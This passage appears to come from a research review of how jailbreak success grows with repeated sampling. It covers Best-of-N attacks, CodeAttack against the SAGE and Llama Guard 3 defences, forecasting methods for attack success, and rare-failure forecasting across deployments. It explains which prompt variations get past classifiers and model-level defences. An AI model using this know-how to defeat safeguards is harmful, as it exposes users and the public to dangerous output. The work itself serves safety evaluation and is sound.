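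For the third test, Hughes and colleagues took the prompts that had worked and drew 100 new answers from each. They report several averages for this, and the averages don't all measure the same thing:

- "Approximately 20%" is a rough figure for all the attacks together.
- At temperature 1, the averages were 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The six text models in the results table do average about 29%.
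- A caption gives 32% for text at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0. The table under it doesn't support this, since its rows average 29% and 33%.

On average, a text prompt that had already produced a harmful answer did so again a little less than a third of the time. The average for each model ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues read the low figure as a sign that the attack exploits randomness and does not find reliable jailbreaks. Whether 29% is low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that each augmented version of a request has its own success probability $p$. A version that has just succeeded is more likely to be one with a high $p$, so the expected success rate on a redraw is

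$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all versions and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance. If the wording made no difference, the variance would be zero and a redraw would succeed no more often than any other attempt. If every version had a 1% chance, for example, successful prompts would work again 1% of the time. If instead 2% of the versions worked half the time and the rest never did, the average attempt would still succeed 1% of the time, but redraws would succeed 50% of the time.

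The results for Claude look much more like the second case. Nearly half of the requests that were eventually jailbroken took more than 100 attempts, which suggests that a typical attempt at them had around a 1% chance of success or less. Yet the successful prompts worked again 46% of the time. Easy requests raise that average, but single attempts succeeded too rarely overall for easy requests to explain all of it, so some augmented versions must work far better than others.

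When resampled at temperature 0, the successful prompts either nearly always worked again or nearly always failed. For roughly a third of the text prompts, the alteration had made a harmful answer the model's most likely answer. For the other two-thirds, the most likely answer was still a refusal, so the original success had also depended on chance in sampling.

### How much the wording matters

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method works by adding variance to the model's input, and that the particular augmentations have no special properties. The evidence is good for one version of this claim, that no single alteration works across many requests. They tried 480 sets of audio changes on all the requests, and no set worked on more than 4% of them with either Gemini model. A statistical model that predicted success from the audio changes and the original recording did only modestly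 better than chance. They had less evidence for text. They had models describe lists of successful and failed prompts, and the descriptions showed no important difference.

Successful audio prompts were also fragile. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, replaying a successful file produced a harmful answer 14.6% of the time. The rate was 9.7% for a new file that sounded identical but had a slightly different waveform, and adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered it to 2.5%. This sensitivity to small changes would make it hard for an optimiser to improve a prompt in small steps, which may be why blind sampling did so well on audio.

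Wording could still matter once the request is fixed, because there may be a pattern in how the model processes the prompts that isn't visible in their text. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) looked for such a pattern in five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. In the largest runs, Biroli made 100 versions of each of 400 requests, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and drew 300 answers from every version, enough to estimate a separate success rate for each.

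The rates varied widely between versions of the same request, and the model's internal state after processing the prompt largely predicted them. In the run with the most answers per version, on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a linear predictor using this state explained 69% of the variation for requests it had not been trained on. In all five models, the same kind of predictor explained none of the variation when given only the input's representation before any processing. Biroli then adjusted the noise slightly in the direction that the predictor linked to higher success. This raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%. Adjusting it the opposite way lowered the rate to 2.2%, and random directions made no difference. In a human audit of this model's answers, only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, so the absolute rates are unreliable. A stricter judge gave rates about ten times lower,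 but they moved in the same directions.

This also explains why drawing one answer per version is sensible. The probability that every answer fails is $E[(1-p)^M]$ when $M$ answers come from a single version and $(1-E[p])^M$ when one answer comes from each of $M$ versions. The first is never smaller than the second. If a tenth of the versions always worked and the rest never did, ten answers from one version would succeed 10% of the time and one answer from each of ten versions 65% of the time. This comparison ignores the computing time needed to read each new prompt. By Biroli's calculation for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, drawing two or three answers per version is already most efficient when reading a prompt takes 0.4 times as much computing time as writing an answer.

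The kind of variation also affects the success rate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the plain request succeeded on 52 of them, close to the 56% that Beyer and colleagues found for the same model. Random paraphrases succeeded on 69, and random character changes on 89. Both kinds of variation gave about 100 different prompts per request, so the number of different prompts doesn't predict the success rate. Scrambled text may be further from anything in the refusal training, or the paraphrases may sometimes have weakened the request. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

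I would put the conclusion of Hughes and colleagues more narrowly.

 

The search has to include varied wordings because nobody can tell in advance which will work, but when one does, its specific wording is much of the reason.

### Some requests are harder for every model

Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models agreed nearly as well as rankings from repeat runs on the same model.

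The number of attempts needed varied much more between runs than the order did, often by a factor of ten or more for a single request. Some of that variation is due to chance. If each attempt has a fixed one-in-1,000 chance of success, the first success comes before attempt 52 in 5% of runs and after attempt 2,990 in another 5%.

Similar safety training at different companies could explain the shared order. The grading could also explain it, since all the runs used the same rule and some requests are easier than others to satisfy with a little relevant information.

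### Attempts have to differ

The calculation of success over many attempts assumes that each attempt is a new draw. Zhang and colleagues discovered that this was not true of their tests of CodeAttack, a known jailbreak that restates a request as a programming task. CodeAttack always turns a given request into the same prompt, and they had set the model's temperature to 0, so their hundred attempts per request were all the same attempt, apart from small numerical differences in the software. Reading the stored answers one by one would not have revealed the problem, because each was a real answer from the model.

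The usual formula gives no warning either. Suppose that a tester has stored $M$ answers to a request and $k$ of them are harmful. The chance that a random subset of $N$ answers contains at least one harmful one is exactly

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts all subsets of size $N$, and the one in the numerator counts those with no harmful answers. With two harmful answers among 100, a subset of ten contains at least one 19.1% of the time. Averaging this probability over the requests gives ASR@N. Because Zhang and colleagues fixed $M$ at 100 in advance and did not stop at the first success, their estimates avoid the upward bias in the shuffled curves. But the formula describes only the stored answers, so it gives an adversary's chances only if those answers are the separate attempts an adversary would make.

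They fixed the fault by raising the temperature to 1 and rerunning the tests. They recommend checking for it by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over requests. The median was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests. A low value is worth investigating, but it isn't always a fault, because a filter that blocks a prompt sends the same stock refusal every time. A high value doesn't prove that the answers differ in substance, since two refusals that differ by one word count as distinct.

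The main comparison tests which kind of variation is useful. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, with no defence and with each of two defences, SAGE and Llama Guard 3. SAGE instructs the model to judge the request before answering. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that blocks prompts it labels harmful.

| Prompts | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
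|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Random paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| CodeAttack, one prompt repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| CodeAttack, paraphrased each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Against SAGE, restating the request as code raised the number of requests broken on Llama from 7 to 67 with the prompt held fixed. A single CodeAttack attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the attack needed both the restatement and repeated attempts. It broke fewer requests on the other two models in the main comparison, with 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma 2 9B. Only 24 of the 67 successes on Llama and one of the 15 on Gemma included an answer with specific, usable detail.

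Varying the prompt got more requests past Llama Guard than repeating it, because the classifier gave nearly the same verdict each time on identical text. Repeating the same CodeAttack prompt for each request got 10 requests through on every attempt and 86 on none. Only 2.6% of the prompts with character changes got through, but each one was different, and at least one got through for 53 of the requests. The model itself then refused most of those requests, so the attack succeeded on only 16.

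The title *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore fits SAGE but not the classifier or the undefended model. On the undefended model, character changes alone raised the count from 52 to 89. Repeating a prompt counts as a new attempt against a model sampling at temperature 1, because the response can change, but a fixed classifier gives the same result until the text changes. SAGE leaves the safety decision to the model that writes the answer, so each repetition samples that decision again too. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0 in a later run, the number of requests that CodeAttack broke under SAGE fell from 59 to 16, compared with a fall from 96 to 83 without a defence.

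## Predicting success at thousands of attempts from a hundred

Few testers can afford 10,000 attempts at every request, and an adversary may be able to afford more. If success grew with the number of attempts in a regular way, a tester could measure the first few hundred and calculate the rest. Hughes and colleagues found such a regularity in their Best-of-N results and fitted each model's curve with

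$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

The left side is zero when every request has succeeded, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constant $a$ is its value at one attempt, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as attempts increase. This is a power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts cut it nearly in half.

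Hughes and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it to 1,000 attempts and extending the line to 10,000. For text, the predicted success rates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For images and sound, where they forecast to 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high success rate. The formula only describes the curve, so it doesn't explain why the line is straight or how far a tester can safely extend it.

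### Why the average falls more slowly than any single request

A power law is surprising because no single request should follow one. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially with $N$. At $p=1\%$, every further 100 attempts cut that chance by 63%. Under a power law, each cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, such as two or ten.

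Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including several of the Best-of-N researchers, reanalyzed the same jailbreak data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that for each request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, and only the average across requests follows a power law. Easy requests succeed early, so those that remain are increasingly hard. After $N$ attempts, most of the requests still unbroken have a per-attempt success probability $p$ below about $1/N$, so the shape of the average curve depends on how many requests have a very small $p$.

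Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large $N$, the average failure rate falls as $N^{-b}$ if the density of requests near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and (under mild conditions) only if it is. With $b=0.5$, for example, a tenth as many requests have $p$ below one in 10,000 as below one in 100.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law when Hughes and colleagues attacked it. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no tail of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

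It is less clear why the hard requests are spread in just this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks choose tasks with a range of difficulty, and that researchers focus more on data that show a neat pattern. Either explanation would make the power law partly a property of the lists of test requests.

### Fitting the spread instead of the curve

Feng and colleagues turned the explanation into a forecasting method, SABER, in January 2026. They assume that the per-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The first parameter, $\alpha$, controls how many requests lie near zero, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the density thins out towards one. The average failure rate is then

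$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = E\big[(1-p)^N\big] = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the total area under $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ adds $N$ to the exponent $\beta-1$, so the average is a ratio of two such areas. For large $N$ the ratio falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. When the success rate is close to 100%, this is nearly the same as Hughes and colleagues' formula, with $\alpha$ in place of $b$.

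To find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Feng and colleagues make perhaps 100 attempts at each request, count the successes, and choose the values that make those counts most likely. Predictions based directly on each request's observed success rate can be badly wrong for hard requests. A request with $p=0.5\%$ has a 61% chance of yielding no successes in 100 attempts, which would lead to a prediction that it never succeeds, even though it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

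The version of SABER that performed best starts from the measured success rate at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx (1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and 60% have not. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 60% by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.40, so the success rate rises to 76%. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.63 and the success rate rises to only 62%.

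Inverting the same formula gives an estimate of how many attempts an adversary needs for a given success rate. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts with $\alpha=0.4$ and about 25 million with $\alpha=0.2$. The success rate therefore grows slowly when $\alpha$ is small. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth, which contradicts their own equation. Long forecasts are also sensitive to errors in $\alpha$. Here, an error of 0.2 changes the estimated number of attempts by a factor of 500.

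### When the weaker attack overtakes

Two attacks on the same model can have different values of $\alpha$, so the attack that is more likely to succeed in a single attempt may be less likely to succeed within a thousand. Feng and colleagues compared random character changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The target was GPT-4.1-mini, and a classifier built for the HarmBench requests judged the answers.

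According to the fitted distributions, ADV-LLM succeeds on 27% of requests with one attempt, and random changes succeed on 15%. In the experiment, random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

The fitted values explain the swap. For ADV-LLM, $\alpha$ is 0.16 and $\beta$ is 0.44, and a Beta distribution with both values below one has a peak at each end. Many requests succeed almost at once and many others hardly ever do, so further attempts add few successes. For random changes, the values are 0.37 and 2.14. Most requests have a low chance of success, but fewer have almost none than with ADV-LLM, so further attempts add more successes. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt is therefore little help in choosing one when an adversary can make many attempts.

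### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The third attack was Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests, and the second target was Llama 3.1 8B. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to measure the true curve. They then picked 100 of those attempts at random for each request and used them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

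The average error was 1.66 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract and the twelve errors in its results table. The introduction incorrectly gives 1.25. Using the observed rates without adjustment gave an average error of 12.04 points.

The average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but less so than it looks, because several of the twelve success rates were close to 100%, which left little room for error. The worst forecast was for random character changes on GPT-4.1-mini with a general language model as the judge. SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would still fail after 1,000 attempts, but only 11.4% did. The forecast was off by six points in the success rate, but it overestimated the number of requests that still failed by about half.

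Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work. Hughes and colleagues had found that their own forecasts also tended to be too low for the models they broke most often.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. But with only 159 requests, the test cannot rule out other distributions of a similar shape, and the part of the distribution that matters most for long forecasts contains the fewest requests. Some requests might also have a $p$ of exactly zero, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, in which case the success rate would level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but 100 failed attempts are not enough to distinguish an unbreakable request from a very hard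 one.

Adding requests improves the prediction more than adding attempts per request. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and 100 attempts per request, using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

### An exponent that keeps rising

In September 2026, Biroli argued that the power law is wrong. The argument models each attempt as a particle trying to cross a barrier between safe and unsafe answers. The chance of crossing shrinks exponentially with the barrier's height. If the barrier heights of different requests follow a bell curve, the per-attempt probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms also follow a bell curve.

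A log-normal distribution implies fewer extremely hard requests than any power law does. The table uses a hypothetical test set with log-normal per-attempt success probabilities, where the median is 1% and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. It shows the share of requests with a probability below $1/N$, which is roughly the share for which $N$ attempts would all fail. The middle column is a power law that agrees with the log-normal at $N = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000$.

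| Attempts ($N$) | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 0.13% |

Under the power law, every tenfold increase in attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining requests, whereas under the log-normal each increase removes a larger fraction than the last. The exponent of the failure rate, measured at successive values of $N$, therefore rises under the log-normal, roughly in proportion to $\log N$. A power law fitted to the early part of such a curve underestimates later success rates, as both earlier forecasts did.

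Biroli's full model has five parameters because it splits the barrier into two parts. One part is fixed for each request, however an adversary augments it. The other depends on the augmentation, so a lucky change to the prompt can make it very low. Two parameters give the average height of the fixed part and how much it varies between requests. Two more give the average and spread of requests' susceptibility to augmentation. The fifth is the correlation between the two parts, which allows for requests that have a high fixed part but are susceptible to augmentation, or the reverse.

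With this split, the model takes the number of augmented prompts and the number of answers drawn from each as separate inputs. Early on, only their product matters, so ten prompts with one answer each work about as well as five prompts with two. By the fitted values, extra answers from one prompt start to help less at around six for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and around fifteen for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the five parameters reproduced the measured success rates at up to 100 prompts and 100 answers with an average error of 3.6 points. Fitting every request separately took 800 parameters and gave an error of 3.4 points.

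In the model, temperature affects only the part of the barrier that depends on the augmentation. Using only data from temperature 1, this rule predicted success at four other temperatures with at most about a quarter of the error of a rule that applied temperature to the whole barrier.

### The test up to 10,000 attempts

For the main test, Biroli fitted the model to the largest runs, which had 100 versions of each AdvBench request and 300 answers to each version. In a separate run, Biroli then sampled one answer to each of 10,000 new versions of every request. The target models were Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B and 7B.

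With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the predicted share of surviving requests was off by an average of about 4% of its value on the smaller model and 7% on the larger one. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution, fitted over the same range of prompts, was off by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7, and a plain power law by factors of about 2.6 and 1.6. The ranking held under Granite Guardian, a more lenient judge, when both judges had to agree, and when Biroli fitted the model to half of the requests and predicted the other half.

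The measured exponents are even better evidence because they show how the failure rate changes as the number of attempts grows. The first two rows below are Biroli's figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the HarmBench classifier. A Beta distribution can also produce a rising exponent for a while, since its exponent is close to $\alpha N/(N+\beta)$, which levels off at $\alpha$ once $N$ is much larger than $\beta$. To make the comparison as favorable as possible to the Beta distribution, the last row uses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to match the first and last measurements.

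| Augmented prompts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Biroli's model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Beta matched at both ends | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Even with that help, the Beta curve rises too early and then flattens, while the measured exponent keeps increasing. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request made up more than half of the surviving share, so one unusually hard request can't explain the pattern.

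In the original Best-of-N results, shuffling the runs inflated the early points on the line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The published line hardly bends, which seems to count against a drift in the exponent, but a rough correction based on the published points bends it in the direction Biroli predicts. After the correction, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts divides $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 1.9, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 divides it by about 2.4. For GPT-4o, the factors are about 2.2 and 3.6. The bend weakens the case for a fixed exponent, but it doesn't show that the spread is log-normal, because a Beta distribution with a large $\beta$ could produce the same bend.

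Biroli's test is stronger as evidence about the shape of the curve than as a forecast. It predicted the result of 10,000 attempts from a fit to 30,000 answers per request (100 versions with 300 answers each), while SABER used 100 answers. With 30,000 answers, Biroli could directly measure most of the small probabilities that matter at 10,000 attempts, so the prediction required little extrapolation. The experiment doesn't show whether a log-normal fitted to 100 single attempts would beat SABER.

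The range of models and attacks is also narrow. All five chat models are small, and only the two Qwen models were given the long run on the full set of requests. Most of the augmentations added noise inside the model, which requires access to its parameters. Biroli tried ordinary character changes on one chat model, with 100 versions of each of 100 requests. The statistical model reproduced those results well, with an average error of 1.7 points, but this test was not extended to 10,000 attempts. Paraphrases and trained attackers such as ADV-LLM remain untested.

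The fitted values also depend on the strength of the noise. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, roughly tripling it raised the typical per-attempt probability of success from about 0.1% to 4%. The five numbers therefore describe a model under one attack and cannot serve as a general safety score.

### The jump to exponential growth

A third claim is that success sometimes stops following a power law and starts to grow exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attacked Llama and OLMo models with prompts optimised by GCG and AutoDAN, then drew many answers from each. Without an attack, the failure rate fell as a power of $N$. With a strong attack on a weak model, it fell as

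$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

where the exponential term eventually takes over. On a stronger GPT model, the same kind of attack left the power law roughly intact.

In this account, the exponential term appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer. If that minimum is 1%, the rate at which all $N$ attempts fail to produce one must shrink at least as fast as $0.99^N$, and a few hundred attempts are enough to see this exponential decline. Without an attack, some requests have a chance arbitrarily close to zero, so the failure rate keeps falling slowly, as a power law.

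Biroli argues that a finite test set produces the same crossover whatever the attack. Once every request but the hardest has almost certainly succeeded, the remaining failure rate depends on that one request, whose chance of still failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, curves for smaller random subsets of the requests left the predicted curve and turned exponential sooner.

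The two explanations are partly compatible, because a strong attack makes the hardest request easier and so brings the crossover down to an $N$ that an experiment can reach. But they predict different results as the list of requests grows. If the attack has created a true minimum, adding requests will leave the crossover roughly where it is. If the crossover comes from the hardest request on the list, adding harder requests will keep moving it to larger $N$.

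A judge's mistakes can also create a minimum. On the smaller Qwen model, the crossover came at only about 110 attempts with Granite Guardian as the judge, and did not appear within 10,000 with the HarmBench classifier. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked a sample of 97 answers that only Granite Guardian had flagged, and found that two were harmful. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to those requests, enough to make every request look breakable. Halder and colleagues used a single language model, Mistral-7B, as the judge for their main results, so false alarms could also have contributed to their exponential term.

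### What would settle the dispute, and what depends on it

The two distributions differ mainly in how many very hard requests they contain, and existing test sets have too few of those to tell the distributions apart. In the hypothetical example above, 5.0% of requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts under the power law and 2.3% under the log-normal. With 159 requests, that is eight against about four, a difference chance could easily produce. With 1,000 requests, it is 50 against 23, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

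An experiment to decide between the two distributions would therefore need at least 1,000 requests and a fixed number of attempts at each, without stopping at the first success. The number of attempts would have to far exceed the fitted $\beta$, because below it both distributions give a rising exponent. People would have to check the flagged answers to the hardest requests, where most of a lenient judge's flags may be wrong. If the exponent then levelled off, the Beta distribution would be right, and if it kept rising, the log-normal would be the better description. Testing very robust models would do little to help. In Biroli's test with 200 HarmBench requests and the stricter labels, 86 or more requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, and all the formulas predicted the result almost equally well.

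For a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, the choice of distribution makes little practical difference. SABER's typical error of one or two points is smaller than the disagreement between judges in most of its own tests. Beyond 1,000 attempts, a tester who relies on the power law will probably overestimate both how many requests the model will keep refusing and how many attempts an adversary needs. Feng and colleagues assume that the Beta distribution is correct, so their confidence intervals cover only error in its parameters. Running both formulas on the same counts would show how much a long forecast depends on the assumed distribution.

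Both distributions also describe one particular list of requests. Biroli found that, under Granite Guardian, the average barrier differed between HarmBench's categories of harm, so a list with a different mix would give a different curve. A company worried about one especially dangerous request would learn little about it from either formula, and would do better to use its attempts to measure that request's per-attempt probability.

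## Forecasting rare failures across a deployment

An adversary keeps attacking a fixed list of requests, whereas a company that releases a model will receive billions of different prompts from its users, most of them only once. The company can test only a few thousand prompts beforehand. If one prompt in ten million reliably gets a harmful answer, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one, but a billion prompts from users would include about 100. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test set in which every prompt looked safe to predict how bad the worst prompt in a deployment will be.

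### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues treat a deployment as $n$ different prompts drawn at random from one source. Prompt $i$ has its own per-attempt probability $p_i$ of a harmful answer, and they summarise these probabilities in three ways:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest $p_i$ among the $n$ prompts.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose $p_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
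- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, which is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

The table shows how far the three can diverge in imaginary deployments of a million prompts.

| Deployment | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance | 0.0001% | none | 63% |
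| One prompt has a 90% chance, the rest have none | 90% | one in a million | 90% |
| 1,000 prompts have a 40% chance, the rest have none | 40% | none | nearly 100% |

In the second deployment, blocking a single prompt would remove all the risk. In the first, there is no especially risky prompt to block.

### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

To estimate the risk of prompts too rare to appear in the test set, Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method. It first converts each probability into a score,

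$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ but has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and 50% gives 0.37.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line,

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Now let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so $-\log n = aQ(n) + b$, and therefore

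$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts $b$ where it should add it. Converting the score back into a probability gives $-\log p = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$. Since $a$ is negative, $-\log p$ falls as a power law in the number of prompts $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides it by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then divides $-\log p$ by about 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. The lower rows of the table extend this trend, assuming the same division for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

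| Riskiest prompt in | $-\log p$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With the sign slip, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

The same line gives the other two measures. About one prompt in 2.4 billion would have a $p$ above 50%. If the model answered 100,000 prompts once each, the aggregate risk would be about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk. About nine-tenths of the aggregate risk would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts.

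Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under broad conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three families, including the Gumbel, for which $\log S$ becomes a straight line at high values.

They choose the Gumbel by a weak analogy with model training, where the error falls as a power of the computing used. Searching more prompts for a high $p$ is only a little like training for longer. The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range that matters either, so only measurements can show whether the line is straight enough. For example, maxima from a normal distribution also approach the Gumbel, but the logarithm of the normal distribution's tail keeps bending downwards.

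### Reading tiny probabilities from the model

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they generated 100,000 prompts with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only for helpfulness, and discarded any that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

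Many of the probabilities were far too small to measure by sampling answers, so most of the tests used the model's token probabilities. A tester can append a chosen sentence to a prompt, run the model once, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the sentence's tokens. The model never has to generate the sentence, so this method measures a one-in-a-trillion chance as easily as a one-in-two chance.

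Jones and colleagues used three proxies for harmful help. The first was the probability of one specific sentence that gives the key fact, which leaves out every other way of stating that fact. The second was the probability of the key word alone, given the words before it in that sentence. This assumes that the adversary can prefill the answer, so it skips the opening tokens, where refusal training has most of its effect. For the third, they sampled answers and counted how many contained the key word anywhere. This is the closest to ordinary use, but it would also count a warning that mentions the word.

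### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from test sets of 100 to 1,000, using the specific sentence. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. (This makes $-\log p$ log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model $p$ itself is log-normal.)

The Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250). Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by only 0.08.

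The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The paper's introduction gives 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the 86% figure.

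The log scale may exaggerate some of these errors, because confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion counts as much as confusing 100% with 0.1%. Absolute errors can understate the mistakes, since they are bound to be small when the probabilities are tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for estimates of the probabilities of rare events.

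The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. The method predicts the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The chance that all $n$ prompts stay below that level is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so a perfect forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. The 34% rate therefore indicates a strong tendency to overestimate, which is better than underestimating in a safety test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced part of this tendency to the way the method ranks the test prompts. On average, the highest score in a test set is rarer than its rank implies, which makes the fitted line rise too fast.

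For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the key-word probability and forecast only behaviours too rare to expect in the test set. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average factor of about six, and the baseline's by about 4,500. The gap is so large because a small error in the fitted line greatly changes the forecast frequency. If $-\log p$ in the earlier example fell by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.5 per tenfold increase in prompts, the worst-query risk at 100,000 prompts would rise only from 1.7% to 2.7%, but the share of prompts with a probability above 50% would rise from one in 2.4 billion to one in 320 million.

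Forecasts of aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 19, compared with about 330 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues built these deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts are for prompts rarer than one in 100,000.

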